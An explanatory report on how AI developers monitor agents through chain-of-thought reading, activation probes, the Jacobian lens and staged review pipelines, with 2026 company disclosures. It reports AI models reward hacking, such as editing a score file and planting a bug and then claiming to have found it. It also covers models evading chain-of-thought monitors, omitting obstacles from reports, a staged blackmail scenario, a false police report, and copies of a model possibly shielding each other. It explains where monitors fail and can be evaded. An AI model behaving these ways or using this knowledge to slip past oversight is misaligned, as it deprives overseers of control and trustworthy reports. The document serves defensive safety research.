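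Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8 percent of the chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and an earlier error affected a smaller part of Opus 4.6's training. A written policy evidently isn't enough, so a developer needs an automatic check that no grader receives the reasoning.

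Even a perfect check for accidental grading of the reasoning would leave other causes of unreliable reasoning. Rewards for a model's answers can change how it reasons, and a new model may pick up habits from an older one if its developer trains it on the older model's outputs. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that these effects matter more than the small amount of accidental grading, and warns against focusing too much on the grading.

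### Whether the reasoning shows what drove the agent

A chain of thought is called faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. In 2025, Anthropic reported that reasoning models often omit influences on their answers. Researchers can test for this by asking a model the same question with and without a hint that favours one answer. If the hint changes the model's answer but doesn't appear in the reasoning, the reasoning has left out a cause.

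The usual reply is that a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down, but can't easily carry out a complicated plan that way. When a task takes many dependent steps, the model needs the text to store its intermediate results, so it can't leave them out and still finish. METR defended the overall value of written reasoning in the post *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. OpenAI makes the related argument that training favours whatever reasoning helps the model reach a well-rewarded answer, so the text should contain the steps that lead to that answer.

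The two positions lead to different expectations only for harder kinds of misbehaviour:

| Misbehaviour | If models can omit almost anything | If they can't omit steps they need |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion | Reasoning may show nothing | Reasoning may show nothing |
| Deleting one failing test | Reasoning may show nothing | Reasoning may show nothing |
| Planning changes across many files for hours | Reasoning may show nothing | Reasoning usually shows the plan |

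OpenAI's test results fit the first two rows. It found its models fairly easy to monitor in general, but very hard in Scruples, a test of whether reasoning reveals that a model is trying to please the user. In a newer test with health questions, a patient's opinion shifted the answers of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, while its reasoning appeared to justify them independently. Longer reasoning didn't solve this. For the third row, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supports the reply to Anthropic, because Astra didn't seem able to hide its reasoning when a task required it.

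A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning therefore deserves more trust when the misbehaviour would take a lot of thought. Many serious violations, such as deleting a database or uploading a private file, take little thought, so the developer has to catch them by monitoring the agent's actions.

Models also write down more than the task requires. The model in OpenAI's 2025 experiment didn't have to write "Let's hack" in order to cheat. Training against the reasoning can remove such admissions even when the model still has to write out the steps of a long plan. The reasoning a model needs to write to complete a task is more reliable evidence, but there is less of it as models learn to do more without writing. Astra can complete many more tasks than its predecessors without reasoning in text. According to the system card, tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task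 a model can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no current plans to offer Astra without reasoning, but the result means that monitors can expect the written reasoning to include less of the work.

### How much the reasoning adds to detection

METR measured this in January 2026. It gave agents a main task and an unrelated side task to do without attracting attention, and the monitor saw the instructions for the main task only. There were six main tasks, such as looking up the number of votes in an Austrian election, which would take a person anything from two minutes to several hours. The nine side tasks ranged from counting odd numbers in a list to a puzzle that would take about two hours. METR then calculated how often monitors caught the agents that had completed the side task, with thresholds set to flag 5 percent of innocent runs:

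| Agent | Caught without reasoning | Caught with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% |

These are averages over several monitors of very different ability. METR corrected them on 23 July 2026, but the summary at the top of its post still gives the older gain for GPT-5 of more than 50 percentage points. The corrected gain of 28 points is still substantial, because the share of missed cases falls from 48 to 20 percent.

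The gain may be smaller for Claude because METR had GPT-5's full reasoning but only summaries of Claude's. Monitors also often caught Claude without seeing any of its reasoning, which left less room for improvement. The two rows aren't directly comparable, since they cover different sets of runs.

The results are also imprecise. About six of the 120 innocent runs determine the threshold, and METR's widest uncertainty intervals for a pair of models spanned about 50 percentage points. METR calls the work early-stage and notes that nobody had trained the agents for this kind of task or tried to maximize the monitors' performance. More capable monitors did better overall, and more capable agents were harder to catch.

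A false-positive rate of 5 percent is convenient for an experiment but would be far too high for most deployments. If one run in 1,000 is bad, a monitor with METR's figures for GPT-5 would produce about 97 alerts for each bad run it caught without reading the agent's reasoning, and 63 if it read the reasoning. A developer needs many thousands of harmless runs to measure a monitor's performance at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent.

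Reasoning also makes transcripts longer, sometimes too long for older models to process. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the worst affected of METR's monitors, failed on 23 percent of the runs because the transcripts were too long. METR planned to split long transcripts into pieces. A developer that adds reasoning to a monitor's input should check that the monitor can still process as many runs as before.

OpenAI uses a broader set of 13 tests, which it introduced in December 2025. Some follow the pattern of the hint experiment. In others, the monitor must determine which steps a model took to solve a problem with only a few possible solutions, or whether the model's output has some measurable property, such as cheating on a coding task. The score, called g-mean², is the recall multiplied by the share of innocent cases that the monitor leaves unflagged. A monitor with 80 percent recall and a 5 percent false-positive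 rate scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25.

On these tests, models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, so a developer can get better evidence in two ways. It can replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. At similar ability, the smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, which OpenAI calls the monitorability tax. The developer can also ask the agent a follow-up question about a suspicious run, such as whether it did anything "sketchy". OpenAI found that the reasoning the model wrote before replying was more informative than the reply, so the monitor should read both. The agent has to do this extra reasoning only for the runs the developer wants to examine.

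### The decline reported for GPT-6 Astra

In December 2025, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards, didn't seem to make reasoning much harder to monitor. It had data from only two training runs and warned that the result could change with more training. Nine months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

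OpenAI tested both models with a monitor that saw three different selections of the evidence:

| What the monitor saw | Astra compared with Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Harder to monitor at most lengths of reasoning |
| Actions and outputs only | Easier to monitor |
| Reasoning, actions and outputs | Harder to monitor at most lengths of output |

The main reason is that Astra's reasoning is much shorter than Sol's at the same effort setting, and more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, most of the difference disappeared, though Astra remained harder to monitor in the test with patients' opinions and in one on destructive actions. Astra also tended to describe its workarounds in milder terms on some coding tasks. OpenAI doesn't think this was necessarily deliberate.

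Astra's better result in the second row is only partly reassuring. In some tests, its final answers acknowledged outside influences more often, but in others the difference came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. The monitor that saw everything, which is the kind OpenAI uses in production, generally did worse with Astra.

A developer that relies on an agent's written reasoning should count the runs that contain almost none. A monitor may give such a run a low score only because it had little to read. Including these runs in the coverage figure would make the monitoring look more complete than it is.

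The decline also makes it harder to interpret OpenAI's evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol. The company had both models continue 54,218 real coding tasks in a simulation, and its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. Some of this difference could arise because the monitor missed a larger share of Astra's violations. But if it caught 80 percent of Sol's serious violations, it would have to have caught only about 37 percent of Astra's to explain the whole difference. That seems unlikely, because OpenAI's tests indicate that highly destructive actions are usually recognisable without the reasoning. Milder problems, such as overstated confidence, are easier to miss, so the drop in those flags is weaker evidence of better behaviour.

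Another measurement concerns how well a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning, for instance to write it entirely in lowercase. A low score is desirable, since it suggests that the model couldn't easily disguise its reasoning either. Early in 2026, OpenAI published its results under the title *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in just 0.3 percent of cases when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so that figure isn't comparable with the later ones, which are for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

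| Model | Followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

A model with this ability may not use it. But in tests where Astra was instructed to avoid detection, OpenAI's monitors sometimes missed what it did.

OpenAI hasn't fully explained the change. The system card says that Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, and that the company is fairly confident it didn't put significant direct pressure on the reasoning. If that is right, the rule against grading reasoning isn't enough to keep the reasoning informative. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's design also lets part of its reasoning take place outside natural language, which alarmed some safety researchers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues called the alarm undue and said the company had limited the use of this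 design. OpenAI is also quite confident that the design didn't cause the increase in control. Yet according to Inc. Russia, an OpenAI study of the models from GPT-5 to Astra lists architecture, training methods and the wish to save computing power among the reasons that reasoning has become less transparent. Both statements can be true, because a model may write less without having more control over what it writes.

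The next release continued the trend. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports, quoting the models' system card, that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising evaluations, which makes good results harder to interpret. Both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. Mowshowitz accepts that monitors reading both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage, but he expects that monitoring reasoning will soon have little value in the cases that matter most. He doubts that OpenAI has a plan to prevent this.

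OpenAI says it is trying to reverse the decline and won't let it pass a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned. According to The Stack, Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that he was "deeply worried" because monitoring of reasoning "has no good substitute now". OpenAI is investigating alternatives, including confessions and monitors that read activations, which exist even when the model writes nothing. Activation probes already do the first screening in its current system, and Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the models that read reasoning and tool use as the next layer.

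## Reading the agent's internal activations

A probe can serve as a first screen because it is a very small calculation on activations the model has already produced. Researchers originally used probes to find out what information activations contain, and AI companies later adapted them for monitoring.

### How a linear probe works

A model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it produces a list of activations for every token. The simplest probe, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. To build one that detects deceptive progress reports, a developer would:

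1. collect reports that people have already labelled honest or deceptive;
2. run the model on each report and record its activations, *h*, at one layer;
3. fit the weights, *w*, and a constant, *b*, called the bias, so that deceptive reports score high and honest ones score low;
4. score new text by calculating *w*·*h* + *b*;
5. choose a threshold above which a score raises an alert.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and training on six reports gives them weights of 2 and −1, with a bias of −3. The score is then twice the first activation, minus the second, minus 3. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts the score into a probability.

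| Label | Activations | Score | Probability of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1, 2 | −3 | 5% |
| Honest | 2, 3 | −2 | 12% |
| Honest | 2, 2 | −1 | 27% |
| Deceptive | 3, 2 | 1 | 73% |
| Deceptive | 3, 1 | 2 | 88% |
| Deceptive | 4, 2 | 3 | 95% |

A new report with activations of 4 and 3 would score 8 − 3 − 3 = 2, which would raise an alert if the threshold were 0. In practice, the developer would use honest reports to set the threshold, as with a chain-of-thought monitor.

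In practice, a probe scores every token, so one odd token could set off an alarm. To prevent this, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time when training a probe for Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their labels covered whole conversations, so a conversation that started innocently and turned harmful was labelled "harmful" from the first word. A probe trained equally on every token would learn to give innocent openings high scores. The researchers therefore weighted each position's error in proportion to e^score, so that a position scoring 3 counts about 400 times as much as one scoring −3. A low score on an innocent opening then adds very little to the training error, while a confident false alarm adds a lot. The same method should suit an agent's run that goes wrong only in its third hour.

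The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds only its own arithmetic. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. Passing the same token through a separate model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

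Storage is a bigger problem. At two bytes per number, the activations from all 46 layers would fill about 377 gigabytes for a run of a million tokens. The developer would do better to calculate the scores while the agent works and store those instead of the activations. A developer that later builds a better probe can recover the activations by running the same model over the stored transcript.

### Probes for deception

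In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) cites it as part of the evidence that probes can detect what text-based classifiers detect, often earlier and more efficiently.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones and found that accuracy depended heavily on the model. The deceptive arguments supported plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters. They were right 70 to 80 percent of the time on models with more than 7 billion, and more than 90 percent of the time on versions of those models trained to reason.

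Even 90 percent accuracy would be too low to rely on alone for monitoring, because nearly all alerts would be false if deceptive runs were rare. Arguing for a wrong answer to a factual question is also much simpler than concealing a failed step in a long job.

Boxo and colleagues also tested whether the activations encode deception in more than one way. After finding a direction (a set of weights) that separated the two kinds of argument, they removed it from the activations and searched again. They found about 20 such directions in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in some larger ones. A probe that works well may therefore detect only one of many signs of deception.

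### The probes that companies use in production

In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a design for probes on their public models. Both systems are designed to detect misuse by people, not misbehaviour by the model. Anthropic's targets conversations in which a user seeks help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Google DeepMind's targets requests for help with cyberattacks. Such misuse is in one respect easier to detect than a model's misbehaviour, because the dangerous subject usually appears in the text, whereas an agent's claim that all the tests pass has the same wording whether it is true or false.

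Anthropic's probe reads every layer of the model while it answers. If the score passes a threshold, the conversation goes to a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and the system combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight. Cunningham and colleagues tried this on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the classifier. They compared the system with three that had no probe, and hired testers to try to defeat all four:

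| System | Computing cost (previous system = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads the whole conversation | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The saving in compute is large and clear, but the gain in security is less certain. Testers found one weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the system in the last row, and they would have found only one or two at the rate in the row above. The system with the probe also refused slightly more traffic than the two before it, and in a separate test the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

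The probe made different mistakes from the classifiers, which may be the most useful result for agent monitoring. On attempted misuse, its scores agreed less closely with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other, even though all of them were trained on similar data. By the informativeness principle, a probe is therefore a better second source of evidence than another model reading the same text. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier let fewer attacks through than combining two classifiers.

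Google DeepMind's work gives reason for caution about using probes on long inputs. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short prompts, using activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then tested the probes on prompts that also contained large collections of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
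|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| The probe they selected | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The first probe fails because averaging dilutes the evidence. If 100 tokens score 5 and 900,000 score −1, the average is still almost exactly −1. Taking the highest moving average avoids this, but a longer text has more places where a harmless passage might happen to score high. The selected probe first passes the activations through a small neural network, then gives some tokens more weight than others within each stretch of ten, and uses the highest-scoring stretch.

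This probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job. Its overall error was somewhat higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's, though the uncertainty was wide. Training on long prompts directly raised the training cost 22-fold. An agent's transcript can also be very long, so a developer that trains a probe on short examples has to test it on complete runs before relying on it.

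Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. But they studied only user inputs and didn't test whether a probe could flag a model's own work partway through a task. Neither company's error rates can therefore be used to estimate a probe's recall on misbehaving agents.

### Turning activations into words

A probe measures only the property that its labels describe. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, presents a method for reading activations without deciding in advance what to look for. The method, called the Jacobian lens, produces a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to write, immediately or later, for any layer and any point in the text.

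To build the lens, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations at one layer, *h*, would change the activations at the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. These rates of change form a matrix called the Jacobian. They averaged it over many positions in 1,000 texts to get one matrix, *J*, for each layer. The model already has a matrix, *W*, that converts its final activations into a score for every word or word fragment it can write. The lens applies both:

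word scores = *W* × norm(*Jh*),

where norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before this last step. The averaging matters because it picks out what an activation generally disposes the model to say, instead of what it happens to do in one sentence. Apart from the rescaling, the result resembles a separate linear probe for each word, with weights that come from the model's own computation instead of labelled examples.

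The words on the list can affect what the model does. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives an example in which researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the activation pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

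The researchers also applied the lens to misbehaviour that agent monitoring is meant to find. In one test before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file containing the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. In another test, the model failed to find a bug in some code, so it added one and claimed to have found it. "Panic" appeared when the model switched from looking for a bug to adding one, and "fake" appeared before it had written anything about deception. A monitor reading the tool calls could have caught the edited score file, so in that case the lens mainly adds evidence of intent.

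The lens may be more valuable when the output looks normal. The researchers gave 40 ordinary coding requests to a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When they made its response begin with "I", words such as "fake" and "secretly" ranked near the top of the lens's output at that point, but were almost absent in a comparison model. Other researchers had trained a second model to exploit supposed biases in its reward system and keep this hidden. In that model, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" even at the start of answers to unrelated questions.

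The lens is still far from ready for routine monitoring. These results come from selected transcripts and deliberately altered models, and a developer would need to know how often the same words appear in thousands of honest runs. The word "fake" would be a poor alarm by itself because it also appeared when Claude Opus 4.5 correctly recognised that some search results were fabricated, and when Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspected that it was in a test. The lens can show only concepts that fit in a single token, doesn't show how they relate to each other, and sometimes produces lists that the researchers couldn't interpret. Running it takes fairly little compute, but someone or something has to interpret the words at every layer and token. For now, it is better suited to investigating a suspicious run than to screening every run.

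### Whether activations restore what the reasoning leaves out

One experiment with the lens gives some reason to think they do. The researchers suppressed the strongest lens words inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it solved mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps replaced some of what it would otherwise have kept internally. If so, the lens should reveal more when a model writes less, and activations would be most useful where the chain of thought is short or empty. However, the experiment tested problem-solving, not deception.

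The lens, however, accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activations, and well-practised skills seem to bypass it. Anthropic's researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the lens while Claude read a Spanish passage. Claude then named a French author when asked for one who wrote in that language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. *Verbalizable Representations* acknowledges that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might escape the lens in the same way. An agent that has taken the same improper shortcut thousands of times in training might then show no sign of it in either the lens or its written reasoning. A probe reads all the activations at its layer, so it could still detect the shortcut, but only if the developer already has examples to train the probe on.

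Those examples are hard to get. Anthropic could test its probe on about 7,000 attempts at misuse by hired testers, but confirmed cases of agents deceiving their developers are much rarer. Researchers therefore stage them, for instance by telling a model to lie. The probe may then learn to recognise a model that is following an instruction to lie, whose activations could differ from those of a model hiding its own mistake. The lens needs no labels, but the models used to test it had also learned to misbehave in staged training. A developer can reduce the problem by saving the activations from every real incident it confirms and checking whether existing probes would have flagged the incident.

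Scores can also shift when the agent does a new kind of work. Suppose that in the two-activation example, security work raises the first activation by 1 whether or not the agent is honest. Every score then rises by 2, and with a threshold of 0, the probe flags one of the three honest reports. If another kind of work lowers the first activation by 1, the probe misses two of the three deceptive reports. Monitors that read text have this problem too. In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller language model, missed 11 percent of the short attacks and 55 percent of the long ones. These shifts are therefore more a reason to measure every monitor separately on each kind of work than a reason to prefer monitors that read text.

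A more basic difficulty is that a model can represent an action without taking it. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it a motive and an opportunity to blackmail an executive. "Leverage" and "blackmail" appeared in the lens, yet the model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. A probe for blackmail might have flagged them all. When researchers told Claude not to think about a concept, the concept often appeared in the lens anyway. A probe may therefore give somewhat similar readings for an agent that has just read a rule against deleting files and one that is about to delete them.

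Researchers can test whether a concept affects a model's behaviour by removing it from the model's activations. In the blackmail scenario, they suppressed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which had indicated that the model suspected a test. The model then attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs, so its suspicion had been part of the reason it behaved well. This method is useful in an investigation, but it requires rerunning the model many times. In everyday monitoring, it is better to treat a high score as a reason to check what the agent did next.

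Further training can alter the activations as well. Anthropic's researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to discuss its principles if someone interrupted a task to ask about them. They then tested it, without interruptions, by giving it transcripts in which an agent had fabricated a bug and asking for a progress report. Words such as "ethical" appeared more often in the lens than before the training, and the average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers suppressed the new words, the score rose to 0.22. Monitoring depends on activations and behaviour changing together, as they did here. But a developer that used a probe's score as a training penalty might teach the model to produce lower scores without behaving better, as OpenAI's penalty on written reasoning made cheating harder to see.

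The precaution is again to keep the scores out of the rewards and to retest the probe after each round of training. The many directions that Boxo and colleagues found offer some further protection, because if one stops working, a new probe may be able to use another, though the developer would first have to notice that the old probe had failed.

All of these methods require access to the model's internals. Companies that run open models can build their own probes, and Anthropic has released code for the lens that works on such models. Customers who use a closed model through an API normally receive only its output. They and outside reviewers have to rely on the developer to run the probes and report the results, unless it lets them run the probes themselves.

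## Combining monitors in stages and getting alerts to people in time

Developers arrange monitors in stages, so that those that use more resources check only what those that use fewer have flagged. A probe uses almost no compute but raises far too many false alarms for people to read, while a careful investigation can settle most cases but takes too many resources to carry out on every run. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of new research, notes that Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's designs for detecting misuse both work this way.

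### Why the cheap check comes first

Suppose agents produce 10 million transcripts, and 100 of them contain serious misbehaviour. A probe with 95 percent recall and a 2 percent false-positive rate screens them all. The developer sends the flagged transcripts, plus a random 5 percent of the rest, to a reviewer, a language model with 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate. An investigator, an AI agent that can look up other records, then examines the cases the reviewer flags, with 90 percent recall and a 2 percent false-positive rate. People read the cases the investigator flags.

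| After this stage | Bad runs left | Innocent runs left | Share that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Probe and random sample | 95 | 690,000 | 0.01% |
| Reviewer | 86 | 6,900 | 1.2% |
| Investigator | 77 | 138 | 36% |

People have 215 cases to read, and more than a third of them are real. None of the monitors could produce this list alone, since even the investigator would raise about 200,000 false alarms if it examined every transcript.

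If the errors of the three monitors are unrelated, their order makes little difference to what people finally see, but it makes a large difference to the cost. Suppose the probe is free, the reviewer costs one cent per transcript and the investigator costs one dollar:

| Arrangement | Cost | Bad runs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator alone | $10 million | 90 | 200,000 |
| Reviewer, then investigator | $200,000 | 81 | 2,000 |
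| Probe and sample, reviewer, investigator | $14,000 | 77 | 138 |

The probe saves 93 percent of the cost of the second arrangement but drops four bad runs. Later stages can't recover a run that an earlier stage has dropped, so the developer should set the early thresholds low and accept the extra false alarms. Accepting more false alarms has limits, though. Raising the reviewer's recall to 98 percent would catch seven more bad runs, but it would also raise the false-positive rate to 5 percent, and people would have to read 690 false alarms instead of 138.

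The random sample is valuable as a test of the probe. It accounts for about 70 percent of the $14,000, because it sends 490,000 more transcripts to the reviewer and about 4,900 more to the investigator, and it finds only one bad run in every five batches on average. If agents began to misbehave in a new way and the probe missed 60 of the 100 bad runs, the sample would contain about three of those 60, and the later stages would confirm two or three. Finding that many in one batch would be a clear warning that the probe was missing bad runs.

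### When the stages share a blind spot

The warning fails if the reviewer and the investigator also miss the new misbehaviour. Suppose the developer measured all three monitors on staged examples, and 30 of the 100 real cases are so unlike those examples that all three monitors miss them. The developer then catches 54 bad runs instead of 77, and precision falls from 36 to 28 percent. The developer can't see this drop in the random sample, so it still believes it catches 77 percent.

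A shared blind spot is harmful because it lowers the true recall of every stage at once and leaves no stage able to reveal what the others missed. Overlapping misses aren't harmful in themselves. If the three recall figures held for real cases and all the misses fell on the same ten runs, the developer would catch 90 bad runs, because the later stages would miss no additional ones.

Shared false alarms are easier to notice but can be just as damaging. Legitimate security work, for example, might trigger both the probe and the reviewer. If the reviewer wrongly flags 10 percent of the innocent runs that the probe has flagged, instead of 1 percent, people receive about 500 false alarms and precision falls to 13 percent. A developer should therefore measure each stage on the runs that reach it, because a false-positive rate measured on ordinary traffic will usually be too low for a reviewer that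 reads only suspicious cases.

### OpenAI's system in March and October 2026

OpenAI's early system relied on a strong model from the start. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed the tool use and reasoning of internal coding agents after each session ended, and sent suspicious cases to people. Over five months, it reviewed tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. A small team could carefully read the roughly seven alerts a day. The low count could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed a lot.

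The company described a much larger system on 29 October in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology news site, gives a detailed account of its four layers:

| Layer | What it examines | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | The model's activations | Catching as many cases as possible, even at the cost of false alarms |
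| 1: reviewer model | Recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use | Judging the agent's conduct with the context the agent had when it acted |
| 2: investigating agents | The agent's full history, and the results of code they run in a closed environment | Reconstructing what happened |
| 3: automated investigation | The transcript alongside network logs and other telemetry | Deciding, for sensitive work, whether to alert a person |

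OpenAI is still studying whether its probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it sends the reviewer a random 5 percent of the traffic the probes don't flag. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that reinforcement learning runs for the most advanced models, and internal use of the coding agent Codex, go straight to the reviewer. The article attributes this exception to the probes' sensitivity. A probe that flags most of the traffic it checks would barely reduce the reviewer's workload, and a missed case in this traffic could be serious.

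The investigators matter because the same action can be right in one task and wrong in another. In a security test, an agent that breaks into a server may be doing its assigned task. NDTV Profit reports that the investigating agent can check an evaluation's purpose and piece together a run that spans several context windows, the stretches of text that a model can read at once. OpenAI uses one kind of investigator to look for security incidents that need intervention, and another to look for behaviour worth studying. This lets OpenAI send reports of odd but harmless behaviour to researchers without alerting security engineers.

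The system covers every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and setting where the model uses tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also covers all internal Codex traffic and most work by other models that OpenAI rates above GPT-5.5 Thinking. The highest-priority alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes.

OpenAI follows its own advice against penalising the reasoning here, so a flag doesn't change a training run's reward or remove the run from training. A run that succeeded by cheating keeps its reward, and training keeps reinforcing the cheating until the developer fixes the task.

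### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose

Anthropic published its approach in a risk report in August 2026, based on data up to 15 July. According to a comparison of the three companies by Diario TI (2026), Anthropic reviews transcripts of internal use after the fact, using monitors that are weaker than the models they check. Another monitor searches training data for reward hacking (earning reward in ways the developer didn't intend), and Anthropic says it doesn't train its models against that monitor. The company states that its monitors cover most high-risk internal use, but gives no percentages.

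Anthropic monitors some of its traffic only by random sampling, at a rate of 0.2 percent, and its incidents during cybersecurity evaluations occurred in that traffic. A single bad run there has a 1 in 500 chance of reaching a monitor, and it would take about 350 such runs for the chance of sampling at least one to reach 50 percent. At OpenAI's rate of 5 percent, it would take 14. Sampling at 0.2 percent can estimate how common a frequent problem is, but it will almost never catch a rare one in time.

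On 18 July, one of Anthropic's models sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia, and Anthropic didn't find out until 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, which prevents this kind of harm without depending on detection. METR also found, in an outside review, that human review at Anthropic ran days behind.

Google DeepMind's plan, published in June, treats agents as possible insider threats, like disloyal employees. It draws on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and proposes measuring coverage, detection and response time. A prototype reviewed about a million coding tasks after they had run and became the basis for a live monitor of the company's agent Gemini Spark. Most of the events it flagged came from misunderstandings or overeagerness rather than hostile intent. A Google DeepMind executive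 told Fortune that part of the plan was already in production, but the company hasn't said which part.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| When review happens | During or soon after the work, with alerts in minutes | After the work | After the work in the prototype, live for Gemini Spark |
| Main limit disclosed or found | Restricted hours for alerts, because of false alarms | Partial coverage and slow human review | Little detail on what is in use |
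| Outside review published | By METR and Redwood Research | By METR | None that Diario TI could find |

The last row should count in favour of the two companies with known faults. Nobody outside Google DeepMind has published a test of its monitoring, so the lack of reported weaknesses is not evidence that its monitoring is strong.

### Choosing the model that does the monitoring

In OpenAI's tests, monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those built on the smaller models in the same release, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, according to Diario TI. OpenAI acknowledges that Sol did better partly because it had tuned the monitor's prompt for that model, and it didn't publish the detection rates. In METR's experiments with side tasks, described earlier, more capable monitors also generally did better.

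But the strongest available monitor may be the same model as the agent, or a closely related one. Two copies of a model are likely to make similar mistakes. If training has taught the model to treat working around a refusal as resourceful, a copy acting as monitor may not flag it. A model with hidden goals might even protect its copies by not reporting them. A weaker or older model is less likely to be able to do this, which supports Anthropic's choice, but it may fail to understand what a stronger agent is doing. A smaller model also isn't necessarily independent, because developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones.

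The worry that copies of a model will protect each other is more serious for models that pursue aims of their own beyond the task. OpenAI said in March that it hadn't seen this, and its staff have mostly encountered agents that were too eager to complete their task. A copy whose task is to find violations has no obvious reason to excuse that eagerness, and might even flag too much.

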